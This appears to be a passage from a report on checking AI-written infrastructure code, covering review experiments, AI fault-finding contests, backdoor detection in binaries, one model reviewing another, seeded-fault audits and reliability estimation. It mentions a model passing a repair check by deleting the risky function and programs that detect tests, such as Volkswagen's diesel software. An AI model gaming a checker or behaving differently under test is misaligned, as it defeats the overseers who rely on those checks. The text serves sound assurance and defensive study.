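Both regimes deal mainly with interruptions of service, but the main danger with a coding model is faults in the code it writes. A day's outage would slow a bank's programmers, whereas a model could write the same faulty interest calculation for 30 banks while its service runs normally, and its developer may then have no incident to report. Both regimes also cover only suppliers to finance, so neither would directly protect a waterworks.

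## Reviewing code with people and with AI

Most software teams have someone other than the author review a change before it goes live. The reviewer may be a colleague, a static analyser (a program that searches code for known patterns of fault) or an AI model. A review can find faults that tests miss. For example, someone reading the billing program's code could spot the fault without waiting for the night when the clocks go back. But controlled experiments show that people often don't notice when a line is wrong.

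### What human reviewers notice

In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them software professionals, to review about 140 lines of a program that manages employees' holidays. For 80 of them, the code contained an SQL injection, a well-known flaw that lets a user send commands to the database through an ordinary input field. For the other 66, the code accepted a negative number where only a positive one made sense, which a user could exploit.

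SQL injection and the negative-number flaw both come from unchecked input and have similar fixes, but 65% of the reviewers given the SQL injection found it, compared with 21% of those given the negative number. Textbooks use SQL injection as a standard example, so reviewers recognise it on sight. They have to think about what the program is for to see why the negative number is wrong, as they would with the wrong gallon at the waterworks.

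The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind. Another 20 people found it on a second reading, but 60 (41%) never did. Some of them had found an ordinary bug that the researchers had also added, and mistook it for the vulnerability.

A second experiment, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), varied the instructions given to 150 reviewers. They read 160 lines of code that registers users on a website. The code had two flaws. It wrote passwords to a log file in readable form, and it protected stored passwords with MD5, which experts have long considered broken.

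| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist made for this code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A single instruction made a large difference. The checklists added no significant improvement, even the short one that pointed to both flaws. Only one reviewer without the instruction found the password in the log, and that reviewer worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

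Neither experiment used AI-written code. The participants in both were volunteers who read unfamiliar code with nothing at stake, so the exact percentages may not apply to a utility's own engineers. The differences between groups are more reliable. They suggest, for example, that a waterworks should tell its reviewers to check every unit of measurement, though such instructions only help with kinds of fault that somebody has thought of.

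### Review when AI writes most of the code

AI also increases the amount of code that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technical chief told engineers to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored.

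The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because it had more developers, but the number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5-fold. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and the median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
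| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes without any human review rose from 11% to 32%, and because the total had tripled, the number of such changes grew about ninefold. The same arithmetic implies that reviewers commented on about two thirds more pull requests, but the amount of code grew much faster. Most of the extra load went into approvals without a comment, which may follow a careful reading or none at all.

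When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, AI-authored ones were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar result from an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which AI-generated code went through 11.8% more rounds of review. So reviewers don't seem to check code less carefully because it comes from an AI. They have less time for all code, most of which is now AI-written.

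Review practice in open-source projects varies widely. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) that most AI-generated pull requests in a large GitHub collection got no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing on the rest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that people who used AI to change code they did not own got approval faster, and with less scrutiny, than even a project's core members. These contributors are probably the least familiar with the code.

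*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that review by a second person is more common in the repositories of prominent AI developers. About 80% of pull requests without traces of AI got such a review, and the rate for those with traces was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. That gap disappears when projects with more contributors are given more weight. But for people who run fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%. Their rate was already about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI explains at most part of the difference.

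### Why few reverts don't mean few faults

Engineers often revert a change that causes trouble, meaning they undo it with another change. At the company He's team studied, the share of reverts fell slightly while human review decreased. Within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-authored change, developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. A manager could take these results as proof that the missing reviews were unnecessary.

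However, engineers only revert a change after someone has noticed a problem:

share of reverts = share of changes with a serious fault × chance that someone notices and reverts.

If 4% of changes have a serious fault and engineers notice half of them, they revert 2% of changes. If the share with a serious fault doubles to 8% and engineers notice only a quarter, they still revert 2%, but the share of changes with an unnoticed fault rises from 2% to 6%. Engineers may well notice fewer faults when fewer people have read the code. By definition, a count of reverts leaves out latent faults, and a 14-day window would have missed the fault in Microsoft's gateway, which was in the code for more than three months.

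He and colleagues therefore treat the flat rates only as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They add that the changes given the AI label may have been safer to begin with, and that their measures miss incidents and long-term maintenance problems.

There is weak evidence that faults in AI code surface after review. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey in which technology managers rated AI code above human code at review, but reported more incidents once the AI code was running. The survey comes from New Relic, which sells tools for monitoring running software.

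### What static analysers can express

A static analyser can check every change in full without tiring, but it can only find faults that somebody has written a rule for.

The simplest rules look for a name, such as MD5. More advanced ones follow data through the program. To find SQL injections, the analyser marks everything a user types as untrusted and traces where it goes. It raises an alarm if the text can reach a database command without passing through a routine that makes it safe. Such a rule needs lists of untrusted sources, dangerous operations and safe routines, and a gap in any list leads to missed faults or false alarms.

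| Fault | Can a rule describe it? |
|---|---|
| MD5 for passwords | Yes, by name |
| SQL injection | Yes, as a path from the user to the database |
| Password in a log file | Yes, if the analyser has been told which values are secret |
| Negative number accepted | Only if someone states that the number must be positive |
| Imperial instead of US gallon | Only if someone declares the units |
| Half-price bill for one customer | Hardly, since honest programs also treat some accounts differently |

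A team can move some faults up this table by writing more down. If the waterworks declares US gallons and imperial gallons as two different types of number, an analyser can reject any calculation that mixes them. The analyser would still accept a line where the programmer had labelled 4.546 as the number of litres in a US gallon, because the label would be wrong too.

The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no program can correctly answer, for every possible program, any non-trivial question about what that program computes. Any tool that checks what programs compute, however well engineered, must therefore sometimes miss faults, raise false alarms or give no answer.

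A language model can help sort an analyser's alarms. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (Surikov, 2026) cites a system in which a model read the surrounding code and removed 91% of the false alarms. To judge such a filter, an operator would also need to know how many alarms about real faults it removed.

### AI systems that search for faults

The largest controlled test of AI fault-finding so far is the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the 2025 final, seven AI systems searched 54 million lines of real open-source code for about 143 hours without human help. The organisers had planted 63 faults in the code. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of them (86%) and repaired 43 (68%). They also found 18 real faults that the organisers had not planted. In the semifinal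 a year earlier, the competing systems found 37% of that round's planted faults.

Those totals pool the work of all seven teams, so an operator who installs one system should expect less. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) report in *SoK* that the second- and third-placed systems stopped working partway through the final. Another system produced over 1,200 inputs that triggered the same fault, then ran out of resources and crashed.

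To score for finding a fault, a system had to supply an input that made the program visibly misbehave, for example by crashing, which the organisers could check automatically. They also cut the scores of teams that submitted too many wrong answers, by about 6% if half were wrong and 13% if 60% were. Theori lost 16.3 points this way and finished third, 8.7 points behind second place.

The requirement for proof kept false alarms down, but it also limited the competition to faults that can produce such a signal. This excludes errors such as a wrong conversion of gallons, which doesn't make a program crash. Zhang and colleagues also tried an ordinary fuzzer, a tool without AI that feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks. Under laboratory conditions, the fuzzer alone found 34 of the 63 faults, including 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java. The AI systems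 found 22 faults that the fuzzer missed, which is the better measure of what AI added.

Models have improved a lot since then. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the widely used video program FFmpeg, was 16 years old and was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. In Voas's terms, the tests had executed the faulty line, but never under the conditions that make it do harm.

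Less evidence is available about the models that followed. The jump in Microsoft's monthly fixes suggests that AI models are finding many more flaws, but the number of fixes doesn't separate flaws found by AI from those found by people.

Long lists of discoveries prove that AI models can find faults that people and tests have missed for years. They don't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many faults the same search overlooked. Aitel and Geer (2025), in *AI and Secure Code Generation*, point out that the value of each discovery depends on that unknown number. Removing one fault out of six is a real improvement, but removing one out of 6,000 hardly matters. (The next section deals with ways to estimate how many remain.)

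### Planted backdoors in compiled programs

Infrastructure operators often receive software only in compiled form, as machine instructions without the readable source code. Compiling removes most of the names and structure that help a reader. A compiled program can also contain a backdoor that is missing from the public source, as happened with XZ Utils.

In *We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries*, Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can find backdoors in compiled programs. They added backdoors to several open-source network programs, such as a web server, and then compiled them. The models could use standard analysis tools, and most tasks required them to give the backdoor's exact location, so they could not pass by guessing that one existed. The team did not try hard to hide the backdoors and thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily.

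In Quesma's published ranking, *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each found 49% of the backdoors. Gemini also reported backdoors in 17% of the clean programs. GPT-5.2-Codex found 46% at its highest setting and raised no false alarms. Across all models in the original test, 28% of checks on clean programs produced a false alarm. The newest models in the ranking date from early 2026, so current ones may do considerably better.

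One failure resembles those of the human reviewers. The team had added seven lines to dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses, so that it would run any command an attacker put in a certain field of a network message. Claude Opus 4.6 found the right function and the line that ran the command, but it didn't check where the command came from and mistook the line for part of dnsmasq's normal ability to run scripts.

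### False alarms when real faults are rare

A false-alarm rate of 17% may sound tolerable for a tool that finds half of all backdoors. It isn't, because almost all programs are clean. If *b* is the share of programs with a backdoor, *d* the share of backdoors the tool finds and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = *d b* / (*d b* + *f* (1 − *b*)).

Suppose a group of utilities checks 10,000 programs, ten of which contain a backdoor, with a tool that finds 49%.

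| False-alarm rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 4.9 | 1,698 | 0.3% |
| 1% | 4.9 | 100 | 5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9 | 10 | 33% |
| 0.001% | 4.9 | 0.1 | 98% |

At 17%, if each alarm takes an engineer two hours to investigate, the group will need about 3,400 hours, or roughly two working years, to find five of the ten backdoors. The engineers would probably stop reading the alarms long before that. Grabowski and colleagues note that the makers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports partly because so many were AI-generated nonsense.

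The same team wants a false-alarm rate below 0.001% for practical use. Their benchmark has only 33 tasks in total, too few to show whether a model achieves this. To be 95% confident that it does, a tester would have to run the model on about 300,000 clean programs with no false alarms.

Established tools also raise false alarms. On one day in October 2025, VirusTotal (2025), a service that checks files for malicious code, received 9,981 Mac programs it had never seen before. At least one of more than 70 antivirus engines flagged 67 of them, but the company's manual review found that 30 of the 67 were false alarms from a single engine. That engine was wrong about only 0.3% or so of all the programs, yet its mistakes made up 45% of the files the antivirus engines flagged. VirusTotal published the figures to promote its own AI tool, which flagged 164 files.

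The AI Cyber Challenge shows one way to reduce the number of false alarms engineers have to check. If a tool has to supply an input that triggers the fault it reports, a computer can test that input and discard most false alarms before an engineer sees them. This doesn't work for a backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, because only the attacker has the key needed to trigger it.

### One model checking another

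People can't read all the code, so many companies now have one AI model review what another has written. He's company does this for most changes.

Surikov tested AI code review with four Claude models, which wrote short Python programs for 26 tasks that tend to produce security flaws. A model acting as checker listed problems, and the model that wrote the code then repaired it. Two static analysers, CodeQL and Bandit, counted the flaws before and after. The average fell from 1.34 per program to 0.78, a drop of 42%. When the writing model also received the analysers' findings, the drop was 57%.

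A second look helps, but these figures probably overstate the benefit. In the second version, the writing model had seen the findings of the same analysers that later graded its repair. Surikov also counted a repair as a full success if the analysers found nothing, so a model could pass by deleting the risky function. Between 15% and 22% of the repairs introduced at least one new type of finding. The benefit was smallest for Opus 4.8, the model with the cleanest first drafts, whose flaws fell by only 9%. The figures also leave out logic faults, because the analysers have no rules for them.

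The correlated errors described in the section on shared suppliers limit how many faults a checker can catch. Suppose a model writes 1,000 faults, and a checker with unrelated weaknesses catches 80% of them, leaving 200. If 300 of the faults instead come from misunderstandings that the writer and checker share, such as a belief that "gallon" means the imperial gallon, the checker misses all 300 and catches 80% of the other 700, leaving 440. A second checker of the same kind reduces the total to 328, but adding more would never bring it below 300.

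The 30% in this example is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real figure for infrastructure code. The calculation still suggests that a checker should have something the writer lacked. The checker could be a model whose output differs clearly from the writer's, or it could be given the results of a static analyser or a specification that an engineer has checked. A checker that gets only the code and the writer's explanation may accept the writer's misunderstanding.

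### Measuring reviewers with seeded faults

A company that replaces human review with AI review should know what each misses. Researchers have only begun to evaluate automated reviewers, according to He and colleagues. The most direct method is to put known faults into the code and count how many the reviewer finds, as in Braz's experiments and the AI Cyber Challenge. Airports measure security screeners in a similar way, with software that adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of real bags.

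A utility could test its reviewers this way during normal code review. An auditor prepares changes that look like everyday work, some with a seeded fault and some without, and mixes them into the queue. The reviewers must not know which changes are part of the test, or that a test is under way that week. In Braz and colleagues' second experiment, telling reviewers to look for security problems raised detection of one flaw from 3% to 46%, so an announced audit would measure how well reviewers perform when they know to look for faults.

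The clean changes let the auditor count false alarms, which matters because a reviewer who objects to everything will find every seeded fault. The AI Cyber Challenge included eight projects without any seeded fault, and it asked the systems to judge 13 outside warnings, 5 of which were false. The auditor should also require the reviewer to point to the faulty line or explain the harm, so that a vague comment such as "please check the error handling" doesn't count as a success. The backdoor benchmark required exact locations.

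An overall detection rate depends on which kinds of fault were seeded, and it can hide large differences between them. In Braz and colleagues' first experiment, the detection rate was 65% for SQL injections and 21% for errors involving negative numbers. A waterworks should therefore report separate rates for wrong units, missing alarms, hidden failures and planted backdoors.

Measuring a reviewer's detection rate precisely takes a fair number of faults. If a reviewer finds 14 of 20, the measured rate is 70%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 48% to 85%. With 140 of 200, the range narrows to about 63% to 76%. An AI reviewer can work through 200 faults in an afternoon, whereas a human team might need a year of occasional tests.

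Seeding also carries the risk that a missed fault ends up in the live system. The auditor needs a complete list of the seeded faults and an automatic block on merging those changes, whatever the reviewers decide. For controllers and safety systems, it is safer to run the whole exercise on a copy of the code.

The hardest part is choosing faults that resemble real ones. Auditors can only invent faults they can imagine, and these may be easier to find than the ones that slip through. One remedy is to reuse real faults that the organisation discovered late, by giving the reviewer the original change that introduced them. If the reviewer is an AI, these should be faults that were never made public, because its training data may include public ones. For the same reason, the organisers of the AI Cyber Challenge wrote most of their seeded faults by hand instead of copying known ones.

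## Testing, and estimating what the tests missed

Testing means running a program on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the correct ones. It can catch faults that a reviewer misses, but only if some test input triggers the fault and the tester has a test oracle, a source for the right answer.

### Where the right answer comes from

The wrong-gallon error at the waterworks is useful for comparing kinds of test because it does no harm below 100 litres per second and never causes a crash.

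| Kind of test | Test oracle | Does it catch the imperial gallon? |
|---|---|---|
| Example-based | an answer somebody worked out beforehand | yes, if the example uses a flow above 100 litres per second |
| Property-based | a rule that must hold for every input | depends on the rule |
| Fuzzing | a crash, or another event that is bad in any program | no |
| Simulated equipment | a model of the pump, pipe and meter | only if the simulated meter sends US gallons |
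| Real equipment | a measurement | yes, if somebody measures the chlorine itself at a high flow |

Most tests are example-based. For example, an engineer works out that 1,902 US gallons per minute is 120 litres per second and checks that the program gives the same result. Each such test covers a single input.

In a property-based test, the engineer states a rule, and a tool generates many inputs in search of one that breaks it. The rule that converting litres to gallons and back should return the original number would miss a program that wrongly uses the imperial gallon in both directions. A better rule, which the engineer can write without knowing the size of a gallon, is that the calculated flow should not jump when the meter changes units. Suppose the meter switches from 100 litres per second to the equivalent 1,585 US gallons per minute. The faulty program converts the new reading to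 120 litres per second, so the test fails.

Good rules are hard to think of. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) had an AI agent read the documentation and code of 100 Python packages, propose rules and test them. It produced 984 fault reports. The team checked 50, drawn from the 80% that a model had scored highest, and judged 56% of them valid. One valid report concerned a function in NumPy, a widely used numerical library, that sometimes returned negative numbers when it never should. An ordinary crash test would have missed this silent failure. The agent also reported a function for putting Easter on days other than Sunday, but it had guessed the rule wrongly. The maintainers said this behavior was intended, because the function also supports an older calendar.

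Fuzzing began as a class project at the University of Wisconsin in 1988, when students fed random data to common Unix programs and crashed a quarter to a third of them. Many modern fuzzers keep any input that reaches new code and vary it. Testers can also add checks that turn hidden memory mistakes into crashes. Fuzzing is easy to apply to any program because testers don't have to know what the program is for, but it catches few wrong answers.

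Fuzzers can also miss a fault that would cause a crash. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the 16-year-old flaw the model found in FFmpeg takes effect only with a video file that no normal camera or program would produce. InfoQ's *AI-Enabled Security Researchers Discover How a Crafted Video Can Provide Attackers Access* (July 2026) described another FFmpeg flaw of the same age. Anthropic had not published most of its findings, so it is unclear whether its model had also found this one.

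Finding silent faults requires a fuzzer with a better oracle. A language model can write one, but *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) warns that such oracles may be wrong, and adds further checks before accepting an alarm.

Tests against simulated equipment have a similar weakness. An engineer connects the real controller to a computer that imitates the pump and meter, so that the engineer can test how the controller handles a burst pipe without damaging a real one. But if the simulator's author also wrongly believed that the meter sends imperial gallons, the simulated dose will look correct. Measuring real water in a laboratory would reveal the fault, though only under the conditions tested.

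### Tests that a model writes from faulty code

An AI model that writes tests from the code alone has no independent source for the right answer. Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, measured how often this causes problems. They took 145 pull requests from three Python projects and inserted small faults that the projects' own tests missed. A language model then wrote tests for the faulty code, and the team ran each test on the faulty and correct versions.

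Depending on the project, 8–17% of the tests passed on the faulty version and failed on the correct one, so they enforced the fault. Only 2.4–4.8% revealed the fault by failing on the faulty version and passing on the correct one. Most of the rest gave the same result on both versions. Ordinary tools would do worse, because they discard any test that still fails on the code being tested. The team kept those tests for the experiment, and they included all the tests that revealed the fault.

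An enforcing test also makes the fault harder to remove. If an engineer at the waterworks corrects the gallon, the test fails and makes the correction look like a mistake. After several later changes to the project, between 83% and 91% of the enforcing tests still failed on corrected code. The faults were artificial, so the rates for real ones may differ.

The remedy is to give the model something other than the code. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reviewed 20 methods for generating oracles with language models, and 75% of them gave the model the program under test. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (2026) instead gave five models only a written requirement for each of ten real Java faults. The resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. But the researchers had written each requirement after comparing the faulty code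 with its repair, so it addressed the exact behavior that the code got wrong. A specification that gives the unit only as "gallons" would not provide that detail.

### Mutation testing

A program's tests can all pass because the program is right or because the tests are weak. *Mutation testing* helps tell these apart. A tool makes a small change to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and runs the tests again. A test that fails is said to have "killed" the altered program, which is called a mutant. If all the tests still pass, they would probably also miss a similar real fault.

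In *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025) gave a language model an example of an earlier privacy fault. The model wrote similar faults into the code of apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram, then wrote tests to catch them. Across 10,795 classes (units of code), the system produced 9,095 mutants (faulty versions of the code) that the existing tests missed, and 571 new tests. Engineers who reviewed a sample of the tests accepted 73% but considered only 36% relevant to privacy.

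Nearly half of the 571 tests ran only lines of code that earlier tests had already run. A team that judged tests by coverage would have discarded them, even though each caught a fault that no other test caught.

Some mutants, called equivalent mutants, behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. A quarter of the 9,095 were identical to the original code. In a sample that people checked by hand, another 24% differed only in a comment, such as one describing a bug that the model had not put in. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, implies that no program can recognise every equivalent mutant, so a tester can't know exactly what the highest possible score is.

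High scores are possible on small programs. *Mutation-Guided Unit Test Generation with a Large Language Model* (2025) reports that its tests killed about 89% of mutants on two sets of Java exercises. The tests wouldn't necessarily catch 89% of real faults, because some faults are missing code. If a programmer forgot that one hour occurs twice when the clocks go back, there is no line for that case to mutate.

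Mutation testing also assumes the current code is correct. Suppose the waterworks' program contains the imperial 4.546. A mutation tool might change this to 3.785, the right value, and a model would then write a test to kill the mutant. The new test would enforce the fault, as in Charoosaei's experiment.

Meta has since tried generating tests that are meant to fail. In *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model look for tests that pass on the old version of the code and fail on the new one, for each risky change. An engineer then says whether the difference in behaviour was intended. After filtering 22,126 generated tests, the team contacted engineers about 41 suspicious changes. Of these, 8 were real faults, 4 of which would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so it is practical to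 have them judge whether the new behaviour is correct. However, the method can't find faults that were already in the old version, and the paper gives no figure for how many faulty changes got through.

### Mills's estimate from seeded faults

Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed in the early 1970s that testers could estimate the faults they had missed by adding some of their own. The previous section used seeded faults to measure a reviewer. Mills took the calculation one step further:

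estimated real faults = real faults found × seeded faults / seeded faults found.

If tests find 40 of 50 seeded faults and 20 real ones, they have caught 80% of the seeded faults. If they also caught 80% of the real ones, there were 20 × 50 / 40 = 25 real faults, and 5 remain.

Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain. Finding 40 of 50 seeded faults is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%, which puts the total number of real faults between about 23 and 30. The error is much larger if the real faults are harder to find than the seeded ones. If the tests catch only 40% of the real faults, there were 50, and 30 remain.

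In the AI Cyber Challenge, the competing systems found 54 of the 63 seeded faults and 18 real ones. Mills's formula therefore gives an estimate of 21 real faults in 54 million lines of code, with 3 still unfound. That seems far too low, given how many flaws AI models have since found in open-source software. The real faults had survived years of testing by other people, so they were probably harder to find than the newly seeded ones.

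### Capture-recapture with two reviewers

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Software researchers have used this *capture-recapture* method for inspections since 1992, according to *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*. It requires only two reviewers who work separately, and no seeded faults.

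Suppose one reviewer finds 24 faults, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first one's faults. If that reviewer found half of all faults, the total is

24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

The two lists contain 24 + 20 − 12 = 32 different faults, so 8 of the 40 remain unfound. Now suppose the reviewers have similar habits and their lists have 18 faults in common instead of 12, while the true total is still 40.

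| | Independent reviewers | Similar reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Faults on both lists | 12 | 18 |
| Different faults found | 32 | 26 |
| Estimated total | 40 | 26.7 |
| Estimated unfound | 8 | 0.7 |
| Actually unfound | 8 | 14 |

The similar reviewers found fewer faults, but by the formula, they appear to have found nearly all of them. Under the formula, more agreement means fewer faults left to find, but these reviewers agree because they notice and overlook the same things. Their lists are what we would expect if 27 faults were visible to both, and one reviewer caught 90% of these and the other 75%. The lists would be the same whether there were 13 further faults that neither could see or 1,000.

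Two similar AI models are likely to be such reviewers. If their misses had the correlation of 0.56 that Hossain and colleagues measured on a different task, they would share about 17.5 faults in this example, and the estimated number of unfound faults would again be less than one. The correlation in code review may be higher or lower.

Capture-recapture estimates the total number of faults from the overlap between two searches. It can be checked against the AI Cyber Challenge, which had 63 seeded faults. The AI systems found 54 of them and an ordinary fuzzer found 34, including 32 that the AI systems also found. Capture-recapture therefore gives a total of about 57 faults, with one or two unfound, but 7 were actually unfound. Most of the AI systems also used fuzzing, which probably increased the overlap and so lowered the estimate.

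Capture-recapture is weak even with human reviewers when there are few of them. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that no version of the method was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, and that the estimates were substantially too low. Four copies of one AI model would not usefully count as four inspectors. Reviewers that specialise in different faults can have too little overlap in what they find, which makes the estimate too high, but an overestimate is safer than an underestimate.

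*STADS* (2018) provides a related statistic for fuzzing. It treats each path through a program as a species and estimates the chance that the next input will reveal a new path. After 100 hours of one fuzzing campaign, that chance was about 2 in 100 million. Engineers can use this estimate to judge when more fuzzing has become nearly pointless. It is less useful for estimating faults on paths the fuzzer has already covered, such as the fault in the FFmpeg line that tests had run five million times.

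### What a long run without failures can prove

The last estimate applies when testing finds nothing at all. If a program fails on a random input with probability *p*, it passes *n* independent tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For *p* = 3/*n* this is about 5%. After *n* tests without a failure, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

*p* < 3/*n*.

A thousand clean tests, for example, put the failure rate below 0.3%.

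The rule works for hours as well as for tests. Aviation authorities want the most dangerous failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than once in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, according to Littlewood and Strigini (1993) in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. But showing by testing that a system meets the target would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

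NASA researchers Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion that year for a stricter target, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, they calculated that a single copy of such a system would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

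Computing time is a smaller obstacle now. If 10,000 copies in a data centre each ran 30 times faster than real time, they would get through 3 billion hours in about 14 months. However, testers would also need 340,000 years of realistic inputs, including the rare combinations that cause trouble, and an oracle to judge every output. Butler and Finelli pointed out that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it.

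Testing is more practical for systems that seldom have to act. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system that receives one input a month could meet their target with 16 days of testing, if each test takes a tenth of a second. An emergency shutdown device is closer to this case than a flight computer is.

Fixing faults found in testing helps, but with diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures get removed first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused trouble only once in some 5,000 years of running. A single customer would probably never notice such a fault, but if 100,000 customers run the program all the time, the fault causes about 20 failures a year.

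Each repair can also add a new fault, so the count of failure-free hours should strictly restart after every change. This is a serious problem for code that AI agents revise constantly. If 1,000 sites run a program for a week without failure before the next version arrives, they accumulate 168,000 failure-free hours. That supports a claim of at most one failure per 56,000 hours, or about one every six years at each site, which is far short of a billion hours. Even this claim holds only if someone would have noticed every failure, and silent failures go unnoticed.

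### How planted faults defeat the estimates

All of these methods treat faults as accidents. Someone who plants a fault can arrange for the assumptions to fail.

| Method | Assumption | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|
| Property-based tests and fuzzing | enough varied inputs will trigger the fault | picks a trigger that chance will practically never produce |
| Tests on equipment | the program behaves the same way in a test as in use | makes the program recognise the test |
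| Mutation testing | tests that catch small changes also catch real faults | adds a separate action and leaves normal behaviour alone |
| Mills's estimate | real faults are as easy to find as seeded ones | makes the fault harder to find than any the auditor invented |
| Capture-recapture | the reviewers' chances of finding a fault are independent | disguises the fault so that all the reviewers miss it |
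| The 3/*n* bound | future inputs resemble the test inputs | sends the triggering input on purpose |

The software in Volkswagen's diesel cars is the best-known example of a program that recognised a test. It detected the conditions of a laboratory emissions test and reduced exhaust gases only then. This became public in 2015.

Mutation testing can still give a useful hint. In the billing program that halves one customer's bill, a tool might change "half" to "a third", and no test would fail. An engineer who examined that surviving mutant would find a line with no legitimate purpose, but a large program can have thousands of them to examine.

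### Evidence from design and earlier use

Since testing alone can't establish very low failure rates, engineers also rely on what they know about how a system was built and how similar ones have performed. Littlewood and Strigini examined how much this adds. If a development method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

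After 20 successes the formula gives 21/22, which leaves a 4.5% chance that the next system falls short. The formula also assumes that the next project resembles the earlier ones, and the paper found no convincing way to measure that resemblance for software. A team that replaces its coding model every few months has even less reason to assume that its next project will resemble its earlier ones.

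Earlier use of the same product is stronger evidence, as long as the conditions stay the same. US telephone exchanges reportedly kept downtime within three minutes a year until a large outage in January 1990. The Microsoft gateway's clean record also ended when its load changed.

Design can help more by reducing how much anyone has to prove. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend systems with few interacting parts, whose failures are simple enough to analyse. The same reasoning favours small changes to a trusted design over a complete rewrite, even if an AI model could produce the rewrite in an afternoon.

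Adding a separate safety device can greatly reduce the testing needed. Suppose the waterworks wants at most one dangerous overdose in 100 million hours. Showing this by testing the controller alone would take 300 million hours, or 34,000 years. The waterworks could instead aim for a controller that fails dangerously at most once in 10,000 hours and a shutdown device that fails at most once in 10,000 emergencies. Testing the controller would then take 30,000 failure-free hours, which ten copies can complete in about four months, and testing the device would take 30,000 simulated emergencies.

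Multiplying the two rates gives one overdose in 100 million hours, but only if the controller's failures don't make the device more likely to fail. The chlorine sensor with its own wire to the pump's power supply comes much closer to meeting that condition than a second program from the same coding model would.

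## Comparing independently written versions

A tester who doesn't know the right answer can ask a second programmer to write the same program and check whether the two versions agree. An operator can also run several versions continuously and use the majority output. Extra versions used to be too expensive for all but the most critical systems, but AI agents have made them cheap. How much they help depends on whether they contain different mistakes.

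### Votes and alarms

In *N-version programming*, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in 1978, several programmers or teams each write a program from the same specification. All the programs receive the same input, and a voter outputs the answer that most of them give. *Differential testing* uses the same comparison to flag any disagreement for an engineer to investigate.

Suppose the waterworks has three programs that convert the meter's gallons, and the true flow is 120 litres per second.

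| Programs with the imperial gallon | Answers | Result of the vote | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120, 120, 120 | 120 | silent |
| One | 120, 120, 144 | 120 | sounds |
| Two | 120, 144, 144 | 144 | sounds |
| All three | 144, 144, 144 | 144 | silent |

A majority vote among three programs is right only if at least two of them are correct, while an alarm that detects disagreement sounds if even one program differs. If two programs share a fault, the vote gives the wrong flow, but the alarm still sounds. If all three share the fault, the vote is wrong and nobody gets a warning.

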